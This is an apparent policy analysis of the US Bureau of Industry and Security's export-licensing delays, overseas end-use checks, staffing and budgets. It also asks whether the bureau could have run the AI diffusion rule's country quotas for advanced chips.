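Commerce declined to comment to Bloomberg, but the person familiar with the bureau's operations gave two reasons for the drop. The federal government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and companies submitted 15% fewer applications than in 2024. Together, these could in principle account for the whole drop. The shutdown took up 12% of the year, and a bureau that received 15% fewer applications and lost 12% of its time would process about 25% fewer.

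That calculation assumes that licensing stopped during the shutdown and that staff caught up on none of the work before the end of the year. The bureau wrote in its annual report only that the shutdown slowed reviews. Licensing staff returned to a heavy backlog after an earlier 35-day shutdown, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*, so the 2025 shutdown may have lengthened some of the waits that CSIS recorded a few months later. But it cannot explain the 76-day average for January to June 2025 or the backlog that Reuters reported that August, which both came before it.

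The delays may also have caused part of the fall in applications. Several firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some business because licensing had become too unpredictable, and a fifth of respondents were reorganizing their operations to avoid certain controlled products. Still, 15% fewer applications should have made it easier for the bureau to keep up. If it had been keeping pace in 2024 and both percentages are right, it had about 4,000 more pending applications at the end of 2025 than at the start.

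### Staff, systems and decisions at the top

An application can be late because too few people are working on it, because reviewers have slow systems, or because leaders are holding a decision that staff have already prepared. The cause matters because hiring more licensing officers would do little for applications waiting for the under secretary's sign-off.

The systems are the least likely explanation for the recent slowdown. The bureau already had its separate databases in fiscal 2023, when it averaged 38 days per application. The systems probably add time to many applications and would have added time to chip licenses under the diffusion rule, but there is no evidence that they became much worse in 2024 or 2025.

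Staff losses fit the events of 2025 better. Bloomberg reported in TTNews that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left by April 2026, a figure based on LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing had left. Ten of the unit's twelve most senior positions had changed hands since the start of 2025. The person familiar with the bureau's operations described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs.

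Federal personnel data show that the whole bureau lost 101 employees, or 19%, after 2024. That loss is consistent with GAO's count of about 533 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024, and would leave roughly 430 people. The bureau aimed to hire 100 more by July 2026, but Congress had intended most of the bureau's new money for enforcement.

Staff losses may not fully explain why the bureau processed about a fifth fewer applications than in 2023. Export Administration lost a similar share of its people, but the departures were spread over more than a year, some of those who left may have been replaced, and companies were applying for fewer licenses anyway. The loss of expertise may matter more than the headcount. Firms told CSIS that applications waited a long time for a licensing officer and that the bureau lacked staff who understood semiconductors well enough. Before approving a large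 chip order, someone has to work out whether the specifications, the buyer and the stated use make sense together, and a new employee cannot quickly learn to do this.

Staff losses cannot explain the rise to 60 days in 2024, because Export Administration was nearly fully staffed that year. Licensing had become more demanding after the new controls on Russia and the closer scrutiny of China, and GAO's findings suggest that officials were escalating more cases for discussion. Either could have contributed, but the bureau has not published a breakdown showing how much each did.

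There is good evidence that leaders also held up decisions in early 2025. Licensing officers were told to "hold without action" all new applications filed after 5 February, according to the law firm Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. The firm's attorneys confirmed this with the officers. Bloomberg examined photographs of an officer's written procedures and reported that the pause was still in effect in March. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that he knew of no earlier freeze on that scale.

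Tim Mooney, the acting head of regulatory policy, gave a milder account that June. He told industry advisers that some licenses were taking a little longer but that the bureau was still reviewing them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times*. One adviser replied that they had not seen a license since January, and a trade lawyer from Microsoft said the process had "basically ground to a halt". Leaders had lifted and reimposed the pause several times by then, which may be why exporters and officials described it so differently.

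The hold began about three weeks after the diffusion rule took effect and more than three months before companies had to comply with it. Exporters who wanted quota licenses by 15 May would have needed to apply during those months, and their applications would have been put on hold with the others unless leaders had made an exception. Even a well-staffed bureau can therefore stop issuing licenses while a new administration reviews its policies, and a worldwide requirement would extend that stoppage to chip sales almost everywhere.

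Evidence that the bureau's leadership still slows licensing is weaker, because most of it comes from anonymous sources. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. They said that a computer system lets him do this faster, and that his predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. Under the regulations, the under secretary settles appeals over licenses but has no defined role in ordinary cases.

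A review at that level can easily become a bottleneck. The bureau handles more than a hundred licenses a day, so an official who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours. Kessler may look closely at only a few and let the rest through. Bloomberg's sources also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word and had delayed chip licenses. The person familiar with the bureau's operations called the claims about Lutnick false. They acknowledged that the administration had taken more control over the bureau's work but denied that this had caused a backlog.

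Responses to the CSIS survey partly support the critics. Several firms reported that applications for China appeared to be stuck at final approval while staff waited for guidance from the bureau's leaders. The median wait was 210 days for firms that had China as a primary market and 135 days for the other firms. However, there were only seven firms in the latter group, and applications for China often raise harder security questions. The 135-day median was also well above the legal limit, so a hold on China licenses would not explain all the delays.

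The administration defends slower licensing as a deliberate choice. In its annual report, the bureau accuses the previous administration of rubber-stamping applications, including more than 2,100 for companies on the Entity List. It says it granted only 16 new licenses to such companies between April and December 2025. Closer scrutiny of those buyers may well justify a longer wait. The argument is less convincing for products like the sensors, radars and sonar for Latin America that a Florida trade consultant mentioned to Reuters. The consultant could find no official policy on those licenses and no date by which the bureau expected to clear the backlog.

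In her letter, Warren asked Kessler and Lutnick whether Kessler reviews licenses personally, whether reduced staffing has lengthened processing times, and whether the two committees that resolve most disputes still meet regularly. If the Operating Committee does not meet, a case on which the departments disagree cannot move forward and could miss the 90-day limit, even if the earlier review was quick.

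The bureau's latest budget request would do little to speed up licensing. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for $11.7 million and 38 more positions in Export Administration, for engineters and technical experts whose assessments would support enforcement cases. Some of these hires might also help with difficult chip applications. But the workload is growing, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires licenses for many advanced chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

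## How much can the bureau check abroad, and what will new money change?

The bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, in 73 countries and across every kind of product it controls. About a dozen people posted abroad did most of them. Congress has since funded more posts, and the bureau has asked for many more. Under the diffusion rule, officials would have needed end-use visits to find out whether chips were where companies had reported them.

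### How a check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security can visit a proposed buyer before it decides on a license (a pre-license check) or visit after delivery (a post-shipment verification). Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in its annual report for fiscal 2025 were pre-license checks, or about one for every 565 license applications it processed that year. Almost all its checks therefore came too late to stop the shipment being checked, although they could still affect the buyer's next order.

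The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. A specialist at the bureau searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers, and a supervisor approves the choice.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the visiting official arranges a date through the US embassy.
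3. The official visits the company, collects evidence and recommends a rating in a trip report.
4. The specialist records the result, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and may have to open a lead for investigators.

A favorable rating means the company is using the goods as the license and regulations allow. An unfavorable rating means there are signs of a violation, such as goods moved to another user. The official recommends an unverified rating if the check could not be completed, for example because the company refused access or had no office at its stated address. The bureau can then put the company on its public Unverified List, which brings closer scrutiny of later shipments.

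Export control officers, the bureau's enforcement staff at embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. Each officer covers a home country and some of its neighbors. For other countries, the bureau sends a "Sentinel team" of two special agents from the United States, who usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the Sentinel program had no budget line of its own. As a result, the bureau could check companies in those countries only every two or three years.

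### What an officer could see at a data center

Before a visit, the specialist tries to get the license and its conditions, the shipping papers, the purchase order or invoice, and pictures of the product. For an order of 10,000 H100s, those papers might list 1,250 servers with eight chips each. An officer could confirm that the data center exists, count the servers, and compare some serial numbers with the invoice. Checking the chips would require opening the servers or running software on them, which the company might resist if customers were using the machines.

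Finding out who was using the chips would be harder. Customers rent computing power over the internet, so a server looks the same whether its user is a local hospital or a Chinese AI developer. The officer would have to ask for the company's own customer lists and usage records. A visit also shows only what is there that day, and the company often knows about it in advance, so it could in principle borrow servers to fill the racks.

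Even so, a large AI cluster is probably easier to check than most of what the bureau controls. A factory can use up a box of small electronic parts, leaving nothing to inspect, but 1,250 servers take up a lot of space and should still be running a year later. An officer who visits the delivery address can see whether the servers are there, which is the most important thing to find out. The bigger difficulties are choosing the right address and getting permission to go there.

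American officials have no right to search a building in another country, so they need the company and the host government to let them in. In its reply to the inspector general, the bureau cited officers' access as one reason it could not commit to a fixed number of checks. If a government refuses or keeps postponing, the officer can only report the check as unverified. The bureau can then make it harder for the company to buy more, but it still won't know where the first shipment went.

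China is the hardest case because its government, the target of the controls, can decide whether American officials may look for the chips. The bureau also has few people for the work. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) quotes a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that cites reports of two inspection officers for all of China. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a former official told House investigators that the bureau had employed one person proficient in Mandarin.

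More officers in Beijing would help only where China allowed visits. They would also need to know which sites to visit, and smugglers don't list the final Chinese data center on export documents. The bureau has a better chance of catching the chips earlier, at the third-country company that is supposed to be keeping them. The diffusion rule would have helped there by requiring approved data center owners to allow on-site reviews and some host governments to give assurances.

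### Twelve people and 25 posts

Published counts of the bureau's officers abroad range from 11 to 25. The counts of 11 and 12 describe the same staff and differ only in whether they include an analyst as an officer. In its reply to the inspector general, the bureau counted 11 export control officers and one export control analyst in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Senate staff found the same numbers in 2024, with the analyst in Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* calls all twelve "officers" and lists their cities as Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei.

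In testimony in July 2026, Under Secretary Kessler asked Congress for money to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The 25 appears to be the number of posts the bureau had money for, since the request was for funded positions. A year earlier Kessler had asked for an increase from 12 to 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025), so the bureau seems to have received 13 of the 18 posts it wanted. There is no public count of how many it has filled.

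The twelve officers were not well placed for a system of country quotas. Only four of their posts, New Delhi, Singapore, Istanbul and Dubai, were in the roughly 120 countries with quotas under the diffusion rule, although officers also travel to neighboring countries. Frankfurt, Helsinki, Ottawa and Taipei are in places that the rule treated as close partners, and Beijing and Hong Kong were under the strictest controls.

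Coverage was particularly thin in Southeast Asia. A single officer was responsible for the whole region and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security singled out five countries for new chip license requirements because of a higher risk of diversion, but only one of them, Singapore, was on the 2025 list of posts. The bureau may be putting some of its new officers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, but it has not announced where they will go.

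### How many checks, and on what

The number of checks rose from 1,033 in fiscal 2013 to 1,509 in fiscal 2023, according to GAO. It fell to a little over 1,440 in fiscal 2024, then rose about 28% to 1,840 the next year. That increase came before the new posts, so the bureau evidently made more visits with roughly the same overseas staff. If twelve people carried out 88% of the 1,840 checks, each averaged about 135 that year, or two to three a week.

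The bureau has not published how many of these checks concerned AI chips, and its annual report divides them by type but not by product. The 1,840 total is therefore an upper limit on the number of AI chip checks, and the real number is probably far lower. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announces that Senator Elizabeth Warren has invoked a legal power to demand information on chip enforcement.

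A large share of the earlier checks concerned Russia. The inspector general's auditors found 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that the bureau's system identified as primarily about Russia or Belarus. The bureau told the Senate staff that 1,304 checks in those years were related to Russian diversion. The auditors' figure is probably lower because it leaves out checks that were only partly about Russia. A check on an electronics distributor in Hong Kong, for example, could concern both Russia and China.

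The new priority on Russia and Belarus seems to have displaced other work. The auditors found that checks primarily about those two countries rose from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in fiscal 2023, and they counted 2,988 checks of all kinds over the two years. If GAO's figure for 2023 is on the same basis, the yearly total barely changed, and checks on everything else fell from about 1,300 to about 1,000. A worldwide chip rule could have had a similar effect unless the bureau had also received more officers.

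Even with this emphasis on Russia, the bureau made few visits along some likely smuggling routes. The Senate staff found that four large American chipmakers, whose ordinary chips kept turning up in Russian weapons, exported nearly twelve times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. The bureau made five checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in neighboring Georgia, where exports had also risen. The staff blamed a shortage of money and officers.

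### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's May 2026 audit covers the work before and after each visit and is the best evidence on whether more visits would catch more violations. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the 676 Russia and Belarus checks, and they reviewed 157 of those checks: all 38 rated unfavorable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 of the 544 rated favorable. This sample heavily overrepresents failed checks, so its percentages do not apply to end-use checks in general.

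The specialists had no common method for choosing whom to visit. Most did not mention using the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist looked for shipments that were twelve months old, and another for shipments up to five years old. None did a risk assessment for their region.

They also worked largely by hand, using filters and spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records. A senior official compared this to finding a needle in a haystack. The bureau's case system, built to track investigations, could not combine data from different sources or suggest which shipments to check. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export systems, so experienced colleagues sent them spreadsheets to read.

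In 111 of the 157 cases, the system's records did not contain the shipping papers or the evidence from the visit. The specialists later produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors had based ratings mainly on the trip report, sometimes without seeing photographs or emails the officer had collected.

The most serious findings concern what happened after a bad result:

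| What should have followed | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A lead for investigators after each of the 38 unfavorable checks | 7 had no lead |
| A place on the internal watch list after each of the 94 unverified checks | 15 companies were missing, and the bureau added 19 only after the auditors asked |
| Addition to the watch list within days | Delays reached 706 days |
| A nomination to the Unverified List where the circumstances justified it | Specialists agreed that they should have made 19 nominations they had not made |

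In one case, a company that was supposed to receive goods in Hong Kong did not respond and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. The bureau attributed the watch-list delays to the heavy workload after the new sanctions on Russia. A worldwide chip rule would have brought another surge in work, and staff could easily have missed or delayed the same steps again.

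Some of these problems date back to at least 2020, when the inspector general reported that specialists used different methods to select checks. The bureau responded with written guides, but they covered only how to enter data.

The auditors also criticized the bureau for checking less than 1% of exported items each year. The bureau reasonably replied that most American exports are outside its authority or pose little risk, so it has little reason to inspect a large share of them. The relevant figure is the share of risky shipments it checks, which neither the auditors nor the bureau had.

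Its defense of the results was weaker. The bureau cited the almost 20% of Russia and Belarus checks that were unfavorable or unverified as proof that the checks worked, but only 38 of the 676, or about 6%, were unfavorable. The other 94 were unverified, meaning the officer could not establish what had happened. An unverified result is still useful, since a company that can't be found should not receive more goods, but much of the benefit is lost if the bureau fails to flag the company.

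The bureau accepted four of the six recommendations, including those for better written procedures and controls on follow-up. It rejected a proposal to work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush. That concern is reasonable, particularly for a visit to a large data center, but the auditors replied that the bureau already sets yearly targets for the number of checks. An estimate of how many are needed would have given Congress some basis for deciding how many officers to fund.

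### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. One defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company and was a senior executive and board member. The bureau calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case. These are allegations, and the defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

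The bureau's investigators led the case with another agency. Neither the annual report nor Kessler's testimony explains how they first learned of the alleged scheme, and neither credits an end-use check. A visit could have revealed missing servers, but the case might equally have begun with an informant, financial records or information from another agency. The bureau's agents can therefore help build a very large case, but this one is not evidence that checks abroad detect smuggling.

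The allegations also point to a weakness in the checks. Officers carry shipping papers that specialists request from the exporter. If a senior person at the exporter is part of the scheme, those papers may be false, and the officer could confirm an invented story. Front companies also make checks harder, because servers may be at the stated address only briefly before being moved. The officer would have to arrive in time to see them, or return later and find them gone.

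### Where the earlier money went

The bureau's appropriation roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, to $191 million. GAO calculates that the increase was 52% after inflation. Funded positions rose by 182, of which 104 went to the new office for technology supply chains inside the United States. Export Enforcement gained 76 and Export Administration gained one.

Senate staff, however, reported that the budget for core export control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. Their figure can be consistent with GAO's because it starts three years earlier and covers only core functions. Their figure is also more relevant to chip controls, since the supply-chain office does not license exports or visit foreign buyers.

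The staff blamed the bureau as well as Congress. They found that it had reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal 2022 and May 2024, and that it had imposed low fines despite having the power to impose much higher ones. More money alone would not have changed those choices.

Funding stayed at $191 million in fiscal 2025, and the administration asked for $303 million for 2026. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reports that a House committee's bill included the full amount. President Trump signed the final spending law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) puts the bureau's funding under that law at $235 million and the request for the following year at $450 million. The $235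 million was 23% more than the bureau received in 2025, but less than half of the increase requested for 2026.

| Fiscal year | Bureau's total budget | Enforcement positions | Posts abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | 247 | 12 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 473 | 30 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 669 | 65 |

Roughly four-fifths of the new money for 2026 went to enforcement, whose budget rose from about $86 million in 2024 to $122 million. The inspector general noted that Congress had provided funding specifically for export control officers, which may be why the bureau got most of the overseas posts it wanted but only 52 of the 226 enforcement positions.

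The 2027 request would raise the total by another 91.5%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026) would provide $414.2 million, not far below the request, but its text was still a draft on 12 November 2026, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

### From positions to people

Funding new positions will not add visits until the bureau fills them. In its annual report, the bureau mentions "a major ramp-up in Export Enforcement personnel" in 2026 but gives no number. Even if it met its goal of hiring 100 people by July 2026 and nobody else left, it would only have returned to about its size at the end of fiscal 2024.

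If the bureau fills the overseas posts, it could make many more checks. At 135 checks a year each, 25 officers would make about 3,400 and 65 would make about 8,800. These estimates are probably too high for chips, because a careful inspection of a large data center could take much longer than an average visit. New officers also have to build relations with host governments before they can work at full speed. But the bureau could station people in several more countries instead of waiting years to send a Sentinel team, and that may be worth more than the extra visits.

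More visits would also give investigators more leads, and they already have too many. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 request, its field agents averaged 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents on similar work usually had 6 to 10. The bureau had about 150 criminal investigators. Of the 52 enforcement positions added since 2024, 13 appear to be abroad, so at most 39 could be for agents at home. Adding all 39 would lower the average to about 18 cases.

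The 2027 request would make a much bigger difference. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a law firm's summary, lists 290 more agents, 40 more officers abroad, and 57 more people to generate leads and prosecute cases. If the number of cases stayed the same, the average caseload per agent would fall to about seven. The results would take years to appear, since a case normally takes four to five years to close. The bureau opened 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus during the two years the inspector general examined, and had closed only seven of them.

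The bureau will also need better computer systems. It told the Senate staff that modernizing its current ones would cost about $100 million. In the case system, staff cannot search the text inside documents or upload Excel files. The licensing database can miss a company if one record uses "Inc." and another uses "Incorporated". If specialists still choose targets by hand and forget to follow up, extra officers will spend part of their time visiting the wrong buildings. The bureau told the inspector general that it was already working on automated tools, "pending available funding". Kessler's testimony on the 2027 budget described the new positions in detail but did not mention these systems.

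Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than the bureau's budget. But the yearly total depends on a few large cases. One settlement with the software company Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. Relying on such uneven revenue to fund a permanent workforce would be risky. The argument also applies less to officers abroad, because their most useful result may be keeping buyers from diverting chips, which brings in no fines.

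### The complaint about licensing and guidance

Exporters' lawyers object that the bureau spends too little on helping companies comply. *More Guards, No Guides*, a note by the law firm Sheppard Mullin on the 2027 budget request, complains that almost all of the increase goes to enforcement instead of licensing support. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026) also warned that the Commerce Department was engaging less with industry, and proposed ways to keep the burden on companies manageable.

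The figures largely support the complaint about money. Kessler asked for $179 million more for enforcement and described increases of about $32 million for Export Administration. Of the Export Administration money, $20 million is for investigations into whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. The rest is for engineers and technical experts who would mainly support enforcement cases. The request includes little for the officers who process ordinary license applications, even though the unit has lost many staff.

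The bureau replies that enforcement has the greater need. Kessler told Congress that its agents had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that companies had come to see export controls as a cost of doing business. In its 2026 budget request, the bureau added that it would cut unnecessary license requirements and move staff to the riskiest transactions. According to its annual report, it also answered 35,516 calls and emails from exporters in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. The increase is some evidence that the bureau has not generally retreated from helping companies, but exporters may also have called more because they were confused or asking about late licenses.

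The bureau's priorities are defensible if few exports need a license, because it can then put most new staff into finding the companies that cheat. A worldwide chip rule would have needed both enforcement and licensing staff from the start. Officers abroad would have relied on licensing staff to record how many chips each buyer was permitted to have, and on exporters to understand the rules well enough to report correctly.

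## Could the bureau have run the country quotas?

The Bureau of Industry and Security could probably have kept a running total of licensed chips for each country. It could also have decided about a thousand license applications a year, but it would have needed dozens more people to decide five thousand. Approving data centers would have been harder, because the bureau had almost no practice at it. More licensing staff would have done little to help the bureau check whether chips stayed where companies said they were.

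### How many applications to expect

The size of the quotas is a better starting point than the rule's paperwork estimate for working out how many reviewers the bureau needed. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires US agencies to estimate the burden of a new rule's forms, but it defines burden as the public's time and expense. Even an accurate estimate would therefore not show how much staff the bureau needed.

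The exception for small orders covered up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year. If every licensed order were about that size, 29 orders would use up a country's default quota of about 50,000 H100s. Across 120 countries, that would be about 3,500 orders in three years, or nearly 1,200 a year. If every government negotiated a doubled quota, there would be about 2,300 a year. The real number of large orders would probably have been lower, since many of these countries were unlikely to buy close to 50,000 H100s.

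Small sales could have produced far more applications, because local resellers could not use that exception. A default quota had room for more than 6,000 sales of a single eight-chip server. If local resellers in each country had made 125 such sales a year, the bureau would each year have received 15,000 applications for sales that used only about 2% of the quotas. Resellers would presumably have looked for ways to avoid filing applications, such as having the manufacturer ship directly to the customer so that the exception applied.

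Officials would also have had to read the applications they refused. Once a country neared its quota, companies could have filed many more applications than there were licenses left to give.

### Three scenarios

The table compares three illustrative workloads, chosen to cover a wide range, with the 37,943 applications the bureau processed in fiscal 2023. Export Administration had about one position for every 174 applications that year.

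| Scenario | Extra applications a year | Average per quota country | Increase over fiscal 2023 | Extra people at average effort | Extra people at three times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: mostly large orders | 1,000 | 8 | 2.6% | 6 | 17 |
| Middle: large orders and some resale | 5,000 | 42 | 13% | 29 | 86 |
| High: resellers apply sale by sale | 15,000 | 125 | 40% | 86 | 259 |

The low scenario would hardly have changed the bureau's workload. In the high scenario, Export Administration would have had to grow from 218 positions to more than 300, even if chip applications took no longer than others.

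The middle scenario is harder to judge. Companies filed about 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of roughly 6,000 if the bureau processed applications in 2024 as fast as they arrived. Another 5,000 chip applications would therefore have returned the total to about its 2024 level. But the bureau was already taking an average of 60 days per application at that level, and it then lost many of its licensing staff.

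Time would have been a bigger obstacle than money. The bureau published the rule 120 days before companies had to comply, and it could not have recruited and trained dozens of reviewers in that time. Its 2027 budget request works out at about $308,000 for each new position in Export Administration. At that rate, 29 people would cost about $9 million a year and 86 people about $27 million, compared with a total budget of $191 million in 2024.

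### Why a chip application would take longer

With 174 applications per position and about 230 working days a year, each application gets an average of 1.3 days. One that takes three times the average effort would need about four days. That seems plausible for a large AI cluster but may be too low for an unfamiliar buyer.

AGORA reproduces the rule's notification form for high-end gaming cards going to arms-embargoed destinations, and the form gives an idea of what officials wanted to know. The exporter had to provide the chip's TPP, its performance density (roughly, TPP per unit area of silicon), documents showing how the maker marketed it, and a list of the approvals the buyer had received over the past 12 months. If the chips were for a cluster, the exporter had to give the finished cluster's total TPP and say whether outside companies would use it, for example through a cloud service.

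An official can check a chip's TPP against a data sheet in minutes. Checking a cluster would take longer, because its finished size is still only a plan and some of its future customers may not have signed up yet. Checking the buyer would take longer still. Officials would have good reason to be careful, because one mistaken approval could put a whole cluster in the wrong hands.

Some of the work would have become routine. A few manufacturers make most AI chips, so officials would have seen the same models often and would not have needed to study their specifications each time. A reseller's sale of one server to a university might have taken no longer than an average application. Since the high scenario consists mainly of such sales, 86 extra people is probably a better estimate for it than 259.

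### The case that it was feasible

BIS did not intend to review every sale under the rule. BIS (2025) wrote in the rule's official summary that the exceptions and advance approvals were meant to "facilitate" exports to buyers in places that raised no security or foreign policy concerns. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* described the exceptions as an effort to ease the licensing burden and concluded that there were effectively no export restrictions on the close partner countries.

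These provisions would have removed a lot of the bureau's work, because the eighteen partners included several large markets for AI chips and most small direct purchases elsewhere needed no license.

Advance approval would have helped with the largest buyers. A few American cloud companies buy a large share of the world's AI chips. Suppose one of them buys chips every quarter for data centers in ten quota countries. Under ordinary licensing, it would need 40 licenses a year, or 120 over three years. With universal status, it would need one approval and would send the bureau twelve reports over those three years. Officials would still have to read the reports, but a delay in reading them would not hold up a shipment.

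The quotas also gave officials a default answer as long as a country had room left under its quota. In most cases, they would not have had to debate again how much computing power India or Brazil should have. BIS said it set allocations three years ahead to give industry predictability, and companies could have used them to plan what to order and when.

This argument is fairly persuasive about the number of applications but less so about their difficulty. The exceptions would have exempted many of the easiest sales, such as those to established companies in partner countries. A larger share of the remaining applications would have involved large clusters, new buyers or complicated ownership, so the average application would have been harder to review.

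### The case that it was not

In an April 2025 comment, the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that the bureau had the resources to carry out and enforce the rule while the administration was shrinking the federal government, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The association's members sell chips and so had a commercial interest in fewer controls, but the bureau later lost about a fifth of its staff.

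The evidence about the bureau's budget was less clear. Export Compliance Daily reported in the same article that the administration had decided to cut the budget for that year by 10.5%, or about $20 million. But funding for fiscal 2025 ended up unchanged, so the cut may not have lasted.

The association also objected that the rule's new country groups would create "complex compliance challenges" for companies, governments and the bureau itself. The bureau already had several lists of countries and could have managed another. Tracing each buyer's ownership would have been harder. The full document runs to about 48,600 words, and companies would have brought many of their questions about it to the same bureau that was handling their applications.

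One of the association's complaints was that the favored group left out more than 20 NATO allies, including Poland and the Czech Republic. The rule's own list left out 19. Officials would still have had to keep quotas and review orders for those 19 allies, which would have taken time away from countries with a higher risk of diversion.

Another complaint was that the bureau might count the same chip several times. For example, a factory in Taiwan might make a chip, a company in Malaysia might package it, and a company in Mexico might build it into a server for Brazil. If the bureau counted every move, that one chip would use up quota in Malaysia, Mexico and Brazil. A separate rule on chip factories could have made this worse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the factory rule presumes certain advanced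 chips are controlled data center chips unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise.

The exception for companies that make or store chips would have prevented much of the double counting, since those companies would not have needed a license for each move. But it covered only private companies, so if a foreign government controlled a packaging company, officials would have had to license its chips and work out whether to count them.

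#### A rush to file

The quotas gave exporters a reason to apply early. A seller and a buyer could make their purchase order conditional on the license, so they risked little by trying to claim part of a quota.

Spread evenly, 5,000 applications a year is about 20 per working day. If exporters filed a fifth of them in the first two weeks, officials would receive 100 per working day, on top of about 150 for everything else, based on the fiscal 2023 total. Staffing for the yearly average would not have prevented a backlog.

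Delays would also have affected who received the chips, because the rule set no order of priority for pending applications. If the departments spent 90 days arguing over one company's application, they might use up the quota by approving later ones. The first company could then lose its sale even if the departments found nothing wrong with its application. Officials would have had to defend the order in which they handled applications as well as their decisions.

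#### Talks with governments

Any of about 120 governments could have asked for a doubled quota, and after each agreement officials would have had to judge whether the other government was complying. Even ten simultaneous negotiations could have occupied many of the bureau's senior policy staff, who would also have been handling disputed licenses.

The number of talks would also have depended on how officials resolved the rule's inconsistency about national status. Diplomats might have had to negotiate with dozens of countries under the stricter reading, but could have concentrated on the few governments that needed more chips under the looser one.

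#### Buyers' own word

The small-order exception would have been the easiest part of the rule to abuse. If a smuggler had set up thirty companies in one country and each had bought its full yearly allowance, they would have received about 51,000 H100s. That is more than the country's default three-year quota, and none of those chips would have counted against it. Officials might have noticed thirty new companies in the sellers' certificates, but they would still have needed to find out who owned them.

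In the partner countries, officials would have seen less, though the regulation was confusing on this point. The exception's opening paragraph required sellers to submit every certificate, but a later paragraph required this only for the largest buyers. Cautious sellers might have sent them all, leaving officials with thousands of documents they had not meant to collect.

The rule also relied on cloud companies to question their customers. If a customer from outside the partner countries wanted help training one of the most advanced models, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the model abroad. The bureau would not ordinarily have seen the answer.

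Signed certificates are still useful once someone discovers that one is false. Prosecutors can use the false certificate as evidence, and the company that signed it cannot easily claim to have misunderstood the rules.

#### The bureau's later verdict

When the bureau abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). These objections concern effects on companies and other countries, and do not show that the bureau had studied its own workload and found it unmanageable. Jeffrey Kessler had already expressed reservations about the rule at a Senate hearing in February, before he took over the bureau.

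A month after the announcement, Tim Mooney, a senior official, told industry advisers that the bureau's new leaders wanted it to simplify its rules wherever possible, Export Compliance Daily reported. He said it needed to find license requirements it could remove, or exceptions it could create or expand, to make things more efficient. His remarks suggest that the new leaders had little interest in a worldwide licensing system, but the bureau might have managed one under leaders who wanted it.

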